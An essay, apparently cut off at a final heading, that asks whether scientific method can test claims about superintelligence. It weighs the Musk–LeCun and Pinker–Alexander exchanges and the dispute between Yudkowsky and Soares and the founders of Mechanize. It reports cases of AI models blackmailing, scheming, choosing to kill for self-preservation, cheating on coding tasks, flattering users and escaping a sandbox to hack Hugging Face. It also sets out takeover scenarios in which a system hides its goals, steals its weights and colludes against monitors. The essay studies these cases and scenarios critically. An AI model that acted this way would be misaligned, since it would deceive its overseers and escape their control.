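# Can the scientific method test claims about intelligence greater than our own?

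## What a scientific test needs, and where superhuman intelligence makes it hard

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People claim that it will come within a few years, that it will improve itself or deceive its testers, that it will kill everyone, and lately that it is already here. Scientists normally settle disagreements by working out what each side expects to observe and then looking. Whether they can do this with a machine more capable than themselves is partly a question in the philosophy of science and partly a practical question about what anyone could observe and when.

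A public exchange in November 2026 followed no such procedure. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Two days later Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, and welcomed his readers to the singularity, the supposed point at which machines far surpass humans and technology accelerates. El Cronista (2026) noted that his post named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied within hours that there was still no "level-5" car, one that drives itself in all conditions without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does untaught, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".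 NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduced his post.

Neither man could show the other wrong. Musk had not said what a superintelligence must be able to do, so LeCun's point about driving did not count against him. LeCun treated driving as a requirement without explaining why it should matter more than mathematics. In an earlier interview, in 2024, Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist by about the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*. He had attached no test to that guess either, so when the date passed, his listeners had no agreed way to score it.

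### Is there one thing to exceed?

Most writers on the subject start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. His *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The statistician I. J. Good had set a stricter standard in 1965, describing a machine that would far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the passage in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. The difference between "all" and "virtually all" matters to LeCun's objection. If driving is an intellectual activity, a single car that cannot cope with a snowstorm refutes a claim of superintelligence in Good's sense. Bostrom's definition allows that exception and others, though he did not say how many.

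"Superhuman" is a weaker term, because a system only has to do better than the best humans at a stated task, which may be very narrow. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence of superhuman ability in, at most, part of mathematics.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that intelligence is a single thing that machines could have more of than we do. He argued the point in public with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, through the autumn of 2026, but declined Alexander's challenge to a debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). In a passage Alexander quoted in his reply to the letter, Pinker objected that predictions of doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to machines, and ends in omniscience. In Pinker's view, any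 intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney similarly deny, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that humans and machines are moving up a single scale.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. To show that "more intelligent" means something here, he uses the statistics behind IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number, the general factor or *g*. Alexander cites studies that found a similar factor in rats, primates and birds. He also cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, by his account, one factor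 explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores.

That 80% is weaker support than it seems. It describes how models differ from one another, and their scores could rise together just because developers built most of them by similar methods with growing amounts of data and computing power. The figure also doesn't put humans and models on the same scale. A person who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly learn to drive, but LeCun's objection is that this inference fails for machines.

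Alexander has a better argument, which doesn't need a common scale. He grants that present models are "spiky", ahead of humans at many things and behind at others, but he expects continued improvement to carry even their weak abilities past the human level. He points out that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "bigger" has no clear meaning when comparing a short fat man with a tall thin one. The ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier, so nobody needs a formula for combining the measurements. Similarly, a system that beat the best humans at every task would be more intelligent than they are, however one weighted the tasks. Pinker's objection therefore applies to systems with mixed abilities, as existing ones have, and weakens as the exceptions disappear. Predicting that they will disappear requires a separate forecast for each ability. Pinker's remark about observation and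 experiment also still stands, but it concerns what a superintelligence could do (cure a disease by thought alone, for example), not whether one could exist.

The cruise ship example does not justify doing arithmetic with intelligence. On the day of Musk's post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. A ranking shows that one thing exceeds another, but saying by how many times requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero, and intelligence has no such scale. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a related criticism of OpenAI head Sam Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence", which implies that equal steps exist.

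### Claims that rule something out

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. One example he returned to was general relativity. Einstein used the theory to calculate that starlight grazing the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. When Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse, they could have found half that amount, or none. A falsifiable claim can still be true, and we may not yet be able to make the observation that would test it.

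Popper noticed that a bare statement of existence, with no limit of time or place, cannot be falsified. For example, an arrival would confirm the claim "Superintelligence will arrive some day", but no number of years without one would refute it. The claim can be repaired by adding a date, as Musk's guess of 2024 did, and a description of what would count as superintelligence.

To describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across all fields, Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that an AI should do at least as well as the best human experts. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* mentions three of them: Oscar-calibre screenplays, persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. A clerk can check a brief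 for invented cases in an afternoon, but deciding whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre takes a jury, and juries disagree. Still, anyone who accepts the list has said in advance which failures would count against a claim of AGI.

It also helps to test the parts of a large claim separately. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that are often made together: AI systems will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He observes that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone could be right about all three directions but wrong about the timing by thirty years, and anyone who tests everything together will not learn which part failed.

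### Auxiliary assumptions

Even a single precise hypothesis H predicts an observation O only when combined with auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on. If O fails to appear, H or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, but we cannot determine which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out in 1906 that an experimenter never tests a hypothesis on its own, and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended the argument in 1951.

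A failed prediction may be the fault of the theory or of an auxiliary assumption, and astronomers have seen both. When Uranus strayed from the path calculated from Newton's laws, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, dropped the assumption that all the planets were known, and proposed an unseen one. Johann Galle found Neptune close to the predicted place in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, because this time Newton's theory was at fault. Blaming an auxiliary assumption is reasonable when its replacement has consequences that can be checked separately, as a new planet does.

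LeCun's argument has the same structure. Take H to be "a superintelligence exists". H implies level-5 cars only if we also assume that a superintelligence can drive and that somebody has given it a car, sensors and a chance to practise. One person who replied to LeCun objected to his comparison, because the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. Another objected to his standard, saying that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, whatever one calls level 5. A defender of Musk might reply that nobody has connected the theorem-proving system to a car. That is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it should expect the system to learn quickly once it is connected. That prediction can be tested, just as astronomers could test the prediction of Neptune by looking for the planet.

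Each uncertain auxiliary assumption also makes it less likely that all of an argument's assumptions are true. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who argue for existential risk from AI throw in "one dubious assumption after another". Five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, are all true with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Multiplying the probabilities this way is appropriate when a conclusion needs all five assumptions, but it underestimates the probability of a conclusion that could come about in several ways.

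### Tests that a false claim would fail

A claim can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work that data are good evidence for a claim only if they fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. She calls such a test severe. High marks on an exam that reuses last year's questions are weak evidence that pupils understand the subject, because pupils who had only memorised the answers would earn them too.

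The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge takes it for a person. He told Live Science that it "is a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". A public debate has the same weakness, because the audience may well vote for the better performer whether or not he is right about AI. Pinker declined to debate Alexander, saying that debates select for zingers and depend on who is in the audience, and asked whether bets should be over "verifiable predictions" instead. Alexander agreed that debates are bad for truth-seeking, and had wanted one for the satisfaction of it.

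An older episode between the two men comes closer to what Mayo asks for. Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. In 2022 Alexander argued that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered correctly. If greater scale had added nothing to this ability, Alexander's prediction would probably have failed, so the result is evidence that larger models improve, provided that nobody had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's published examples. But such a simple sum cannot show how far the improvement goes.

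### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Most evidence refutes nothing outright but ought to shift people's confidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds. Suppose someone gives a claim prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She then learns something she would expect with probability 80% if the claim were true and 10% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her odds rise to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and her probability to about 67%. A colleague who started at 1 to 99 and accepts the same ratio ends at 8 to 99, or about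 7%. They still disagree, but two more independent pieces of evidence of equal strength would bring the colleague to about 5 to 1 in favour. Popper's refutation is the extreme case, in which the evidence has probability zero if the claim is true.

When the ratio is close to 1, the evidence hardly matters, however dramatic it is. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Musk has pointed to AI systems hacking outside targets as a sign of the singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that OpenAI had simply not sandboxed the model properly, meaning it had not sealed the model off from other networks. Bad sandboxing makes a break-in fairly likely with or without a superintelligence, so on Crowcroft's reading the ratio is near 1. Both men accept that the event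 happened, but they differ over how probable it was without a superintelligence. Measuring how often ordinary models escape from equally poor confinement could narrow that difference.

The other half of the ratio is harder to estimate because researchers have no superintelligence to observe. They must derive that probability from an argument rather than from observed frequencies. Mayo distrusts prior probabilities for hypotheses of this sort. Bayesians answer that anyone who acts on a forecast already has a prior, even if they haven't written it down.

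### Testing what happens only once

Geologists test hypotheses about events they cannot repeat. This answers an objection people sometimes raise, that science cannot study the arrival of superintelligence because it would happen only once. In papers of 2001 and 2002, the philosopher Carol Cleland argued that historical scientists test their hypotheses by searching for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that a layer of clay from the time of the dinosaurs' extinction contains far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. Other researchers later found quartz grains in the same layer with the marks of a violent shock, and then a crater of the right age on the Mexican coast. In Bayesian terms, each trace has a high likelihood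 ratio, meaning it is much more probable if there was an impact than if there wasn't, and the ratios multiply to the extent that the traces are independent.

Cleland bases the method on an asymmetry between past and future. A past event usually leaves many scattered traces, a few of which are enough to infer it, but no small part of the present determines what happens next. Her account therefore helps with a claim that something has happened, such as Musk's, and much less with a forecast. It applies to a forecast only where the predicted event has early stages that would already have left traces. Seth's opinion that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight is consistent with this. Bostrom is more pessimistic and, The Week reports, compares reaching the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the point of no return and everything seems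 the same as before.

### Four obstacles

Dinosaurs are extinct, but they left remains that people can interpret, and they could not influence the interpretation. Claims about machines more intelligent than humans are difficult to test for four separate reasons.

If the system doesn't exist yet, a forecaster can extend a trend, as Alexander does from GPT-3 to GPT-9, or use a stand-in experiment on an accessible system to learn about the inaccessible one. Both methods assume that the later system will resemble the earlier ones in the respect that matters, and the only way to check this auxiliary assumption directly is to test the later system.

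The judge may not recognise a right answer. Examiners normally score a system against ground truth, the correct answers they already have, but they have none for a question that no human has solved. This is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. The factors of a huge number may take years to find, but examiners can check them with one multiplication. There is no similarly quick way to check a fifty-year plan for a national economy.

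The system being tested may influence the result. A stone falls the same way whether or not a physicist is watching, but a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligence waits to act until its makers believe they have solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals they intend. Pinker (2026) retells this ending in his answer of 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. If a hostile system would behave that way, good behaviour is about as probable from a hostile system as from a friendly one, and the likelihood ratio is back near 1.

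Finally, the decisive trial may be impossible to run safely or to repeat. In the *AI 2027* scenario, biological weapons kill almost everyone in 2030, and testing this by experiment would be unethical. Harmless trials can also be impossible to repeat. If superintelligence transformed the world economy, economists could observe the change only once, with no similar world without superintelligence for comparison.

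A claim may face one of these obstacles or several. Alpöge's proof is harmless and mathematicians can recheck it freely, but they may not be able to follow it. The only obstacle to testing a forecast that AI will do most AI research by 2028 is that the AI doesn't exist yet, and in 2028 people can check who did the work. A model that hides its abilities may already exist, and it may hide them even on questions whose answers its testers know. The claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone is hard to test because the system doesn't exist, it might conceal its intentions, and nobody should run the trial, though the outcome would be easy to recognise.

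## The dispute over whether "superhuman AI would kill everyone" can be falsified

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the best-known statement of the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers were warning about AI long before large language models existed. Two months after the book came out, the founders of an AI company replied that nobody could test the theory behind it.

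Taken literally, the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone is falsifiable, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people were still alive years later. But the only direct test is to build one, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent, and nobody would survive to record a result that confirmed the claim. The dispute is therefore about whether any other evidence, particularly from today's AI systems, counts for or against it.

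### The argument of the book

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and sets out its premises. They first argue that someone will eventually build superintelligence, though they give no date. Their reasons are that executives are planning it and expect to profit, that AI systems could take over much of the research, and that no law of physics keeps silicon below the level of the brain.

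They then argue that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers choose a mathematical structure and an optimisation algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, while processing trillions of words. The weights determine what the system does, but nobody can predict its behaviour by reading them, much as parents cannot predict a baby's character by reading its DNA.

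Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. A chess engine wants to win in this sense, because it defends its queen and lays traps. The system may end up wanting something far from what its trainers had in mind. For example, evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and humans came to crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict" and think they are extremely unlikely to match ours.

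They argue that a superintelligence with such preferences would have little use for humans and would win any conflict. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The machine could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that people haven't discovered yet.

The last premise is that engineers can test ways of controlling an AI's goals and correct their mistakes only while the AI is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, the methods must already work, because a failure would leave nobody alive to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty, and compare it to launching a space probe whose faults appear only when it is out of reach. They conclude that governments should agree by treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence.

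Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill Roose. Suppose this requires that someone builds a superintelligence, its goals are wrong, it defeats humanity, and nobody corrects it in time. For the combined probability to be 99.5%, each condition needs a probability of about 99.9%, given the ones before it. Kraus calls such confidence premature, and thinks it is equally premature for sceptics to declare victory.

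### The objection from Mechanize

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call this claim theology rather than science. They founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI. They open by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They have a financial interest in the book being wrong, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but not to reject them.

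They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence. But the book contains a theory about how present training methods affect a system's motives, and developers have already trained many systems by those methods. If the theory makes no testable predictions about these systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also think its most natural prediction has failed, because millions of people use AI every day, often in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone.

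Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated part of this. They write that a language model learns from the internet to imitate people, and its developers then train it repeatedly until it sounds friendly. The model would sound friendly after this training whatever its goals were, so its friendliness is weak evidence about those goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be equally suspicious of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

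The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people trust the coworker after knowing many coworkers and almost no poisoners, and there is no such record for machines able to kill everyone. The cookies would also be less reassuring if the company had fired everyone who didn't bring some. But Barnett and colleagues are right that someone who discounts good behaviour needs other evidence of bad motives.

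S.K., a defender of the book who annotated the essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reason why nobody has caught a model attempting a takeover. No existing model could survive without people, so one that attacked them would gain nothing. A model could be waiting for its chance, like the superintelligence in *AI 2027*, so even a billion friendly conversations with weak models cannot show whether stronger ones would stay safe or attack.

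This reply is logically sound, but anyone can use it to defend any claim about a level of ability that no system has reached. Someone could also say that AI systems become benevolent once they are strong enough. To prefer one such theory to another, we need a reason why behaviour would change at that point. S.K.'s reason is that a system with hostile goals would wait until it could win. That assumes that training ever stronger models produces hostile goals before the power to act on them, and researchers can look for such goals in weaker systems.

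Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum replied more generally to the essay by Barnett and colleagues that a claim can be well supported by argument before anyone has tested it. One wrote that if a person can describe a deceptive strategy that current models are too weak to carry out, that is enough reason to worry about stronger models. Such a description is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not show that disaster is nearly certain, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

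### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. In an online supplement to the book they list six observations:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
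- ChatGPT became a flatterer after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that one would expect the behavior on this list if AI systems have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make AIs nice, as they say the AI companies claim. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person. They think human-like drives explain the list better, and that it therefore supports the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

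Evidence favours a theory only over rivals that make the evidence less probable, and here there are two rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a probability of one third to each of three theories: alien drives, human-like drives and easy niceness. Suppose also that the six observations were 80% likely on either of the first two theories and 20% likely on the third. Bayes' rule then puts alien drives at 44%, human-like drives at 44% and easy niceness at 11%. In this example, the observations count heavily against easy niceness but don't help to decide between alien and human-like drives. For them to count against alien drives, as Barnett and colleagues say they do, they must have been clearly less likely on that theory. If they were 40% likely on it instead of 80%, alien drives would fall to 29% and human-like drives would rise to 57%.

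Under the first set of numbers, the probability of alien drives would have fallen from 33% to 17% if models had done none of these things. Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for a theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, must therefore count its absence as evidence against the theory, although the two effects need not be equally large. Barnett and colleagues point out that the behaviours on the list are rare. If these behaviours become rarer as models improve, and the models are not just hiding them better, Yudkowsky and Soares should become somewhat less confident.

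Evidence that an AI has alien rather than human drives would have to be behavior that is unlikely in a human-like mind. S.K. suggests the fascination with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, to the point of getting users to post about it on Reddit, and the "spiritual bliss" that Claude models drifted into when talking to each other. These are better candidates than blackmail, but the internet contains a lot of mystical writing, and a model that imitated it would be imitating people. S.K. also says that Grok became MechaHitler after an xAI employee told it, in a badly written instruction, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Although antisemitism is human, hardly anyone would start acting like Hitler after being given that instruction.

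One commenter on the forum thought the question of how alien AI would be was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. S.K. adds that people with ordinary human drives carried out the Nazi genocide. Barnett and colleagues reply that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, so the two ought to accept equally intelligent machines with a similar morality. S.K. answers that a single superintelligent human could not kill everyone and rebuild civilisation alone, and would have to win over others, whereas AI systems could coordinate much more easily. If S.K. is right, the danger comes mainly from how much power AI systems would have, and evidence about how alien they are matters less than either side's essay or book suggests.

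### What would count for or against each premise

The prediction that someone will eventually build superintelligence has no date and is therefore unfalsifiable. The claim in the title, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", doesn't depend on that prediction, since it could be true even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. The prediction does matter for how urgently governments should act.

Researchers can use systems too weak to be dangerous to test the premise that nobody understands an AI model's weights. For example, one group trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another tries to work out the goal from the weights and predict how the model will act in new situations. If the second group regularly succeeded, even as models grew, that would count against the premise. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it, so this success alone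 would not satisfy them.

Testing the claim that trained systems acquire goals their trainers did not intend means observing what a model pursues outside the situations it was trained on. Barnett and colleagues expect this to stay close to what it was trained to pursue. They think training resembles upbringing more than evolution, because evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts every weight in the network directly. They say that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. S.K. objects that this fails for extramarital sex. A forum commenter doubts that developers have such fine control, because developers specify only a simple measure of error and a rule for reducing it, both of which would easily fit into a genome.

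Experiments can provide better evidence here than analogies. In a 1998 study, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward on each lap. Another commenter cited this to argue that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting such failures, since researchers knew of them before his institute existed. That is a fair point, but the result still supports a mild form of the premise. The stronger form, that a system's goals are practically impossible to predict, would lose support if models' behaviour in unfamiliar situations followed their training more and more closely as they became more capable.

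Researchers can also test parts of the claim that a superintelligence would win. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that each step gives people a chance to stop it. Security teams can have AI models attempt the theft under controlled conditions, and laboratories can check whether their own staff would fill a dangerous order. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up work that depends on physical experiments. If experiments stayed slow no matter how clever the planner, that would be evidence against a quick victory. Kraus also suggests using weaker models to watch stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to collude, and experimenters can check how often that happens. But nobody can stage the whole conflict, and a superintelligence might take a route nobody had thought to guard.

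### The premise with no safe test

The single-trial premise combines two claims. The first is close to a truism. If AI systems ever become able to kill everyone, there will be a first one that can, and if it does, there will be no second attempt. The second claim is the substantive one, that methods which worked on weaker systems will probably fail on that first system.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between before and after. They say that Microsoft is hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and that AI systems will likewise spend a long time in between, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Developers can observe problems in that period and correct them, as engineers did with cars and planes. Language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

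Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this argument in their supplement. They write that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them, and that relying on methods tested on the former is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. They don't think slow progress would help either. They argue that if you tried to enslave a brood of young dragons, it would hardly matter how fast they grew, because they would all roast you once mature. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody knows how upbringing affects dragons' behaviour. Kraus also finds no clear explanation of why there should be such a clean break between the two regimes. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a jump like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

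Yet the theory that iteration will be enough also goes beyond what has been tested. After *n* successes in a row, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the four steps from GPT-1 to GPT-5, that is 5/6, or about 83%. This estimate holds only if the next step resembles the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Even if it does, a one in six chance of failure is high when failure means extinction. S.K. says that a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence, even if the other 80% led to utopia.

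Developers could get better evidence by taking a safety method that works on one generation of models, applying it unchanged to a much more capable generation, and counting the failures. It would support Yudkowsky and Soares if the method needed repairs every time, and their critics if it kept working across several large jumps in ability. These tests cannot include the most important step, the first system strong enough to defeat humanity, and people may not know beforehand which step that is.

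It would help if both sides said in advance how many failures or successes would change their minds, because otherwise almost any event fits both theories. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a believer in iteration could say that people noticed the problem and survived to fix it, which is how iteration works, while a believer in the book could say that a leading company had failed to contain a system much weaker than a superintelligence.

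### Academic attempts to sort the claims

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant work. Many left AGI poorly defined, several assumed that machines would become conscious, and almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures described in this literature can't be proven or disproven, only judged for plausibility.

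This is a useful criticism of how people write about the subject, but it is too sweeping as a verdict on testability, and the sample of papers behind it includes counterexamples. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, which would be proven false if humans were still in control in 2101. The literature search also predates the book and excluded work that was not peer-reviewed, where much of the debate takes place.

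In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) divides AI risks into observable ones, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He writes that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or uncontrollable lethal misalignment in the sixty years since Good described an intelligence explosion. He thinks this absence should lower our confidence that a catastrophe will happen soon.

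That follows only to the extent that the theory led us to expect these things by now. Good expected machines to improve themselves rapidly once they were better than people at designing machines, so he would have expected no explosion before then. The absence counts more heavily against someone who predicted an explosion by 2020. El Louadi's division is also less clear than it looks, because his main example of an observable risk, that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", is itself a forecast. His record stops in November 2025, and someone updating it would have to decide whether the break-in at Hugging Face was a case of autonomous strategic awareness.

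More data about current systems may do little to settle the matter. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and the models classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the state of the technology, but they differ on how fast AI will improve and on whether people could recover from its failures, which is the dispute over the single-trial premise.

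Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that researchers break the risk into steps and look for evidence on each. An AI does something dangerous, the effects spread, attempts to stop it fail, a catastrophe follows, and finally people fail to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. They write the total probability of an existential outcome as

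P(E) = p × (1 − Q) + P(E without the catastrophe)

Here p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the probability that, if one happens, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and a permanent loss of control. The last term covers outcomes without a sudden disaster, such as people gradually handing over all their decisions. If p were 10% and Q were 90%, the first term would be 1%. We can learn something about p from tests of current models, but very little about Q.

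The separation works well for accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe an opponent that would deliberately prevent recovery, so on their theory Q is close to zero. To argue for a higher value, a critic would need evidence about how people might survive an intelligent enemy. Records of past earthquakes and power cuts do not provide that evidence.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before anyone settles these questions. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, it may come too late to prevent the harm.

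Under the simplest decision rule, a government should act now if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that acting will prevent a disaster, L is the loss from the disaster and C is the cost of acting. It should wait only if waiting is likely to bring better information in time. Barnett and colleagues expect problems to show up while people can still correct them, so in their view waiting does little harm. If the single-trial premise is true, the only conclusive evidence is the disaster itself, and a government that waits for it will never act.

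The Report describes two ways to soften the dilemma. Developers and governments can agree in advance on warning signs that will trigger particular safety measures, which works if the signs appear early enough and the AI does not hide them. Or governments can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that this burden of proof is heavy because developers have to show that something will not happen, and they can't ethically test a system until it fails if the failure might destroy civilisation.

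If a system has a probability *f* of failing in each independent trial, it will pass *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, so a thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and confirming that by flying alone would take about three billion hours without one. They rely instead on known failure rates of parts and on backup systems. Navaie mentions the aviation standard as an analogy, not a target, because nobody has comparable failure data for AI. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the trials as outside them.

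Navaie proposes eight rules for safety research, including independent verification of important claims. In a pilot study, he checked ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Researchers could start doing these checks now, since they don't require a superintelligence.

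## The intelligence explosion: a forecast with a measurable part

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to take over much of the research that produces better AI. I. J. Good based a forecast on this idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000. Nobody did, so his date was wrong, but that doesn't count against his claim that such a machine would start an intelligence explosion.

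Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better one may only manage a slight improvement. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10% more capable, the next is 5% more capable than that, and the gain keeps halving. No machine in the series will be more than about 21% more capable than the first. If every gain is 10% instead, the seventy-third successor will be a thousand times as capable as the first machine. Good's argument does not establish which series to expect.

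### Chalmers's premises

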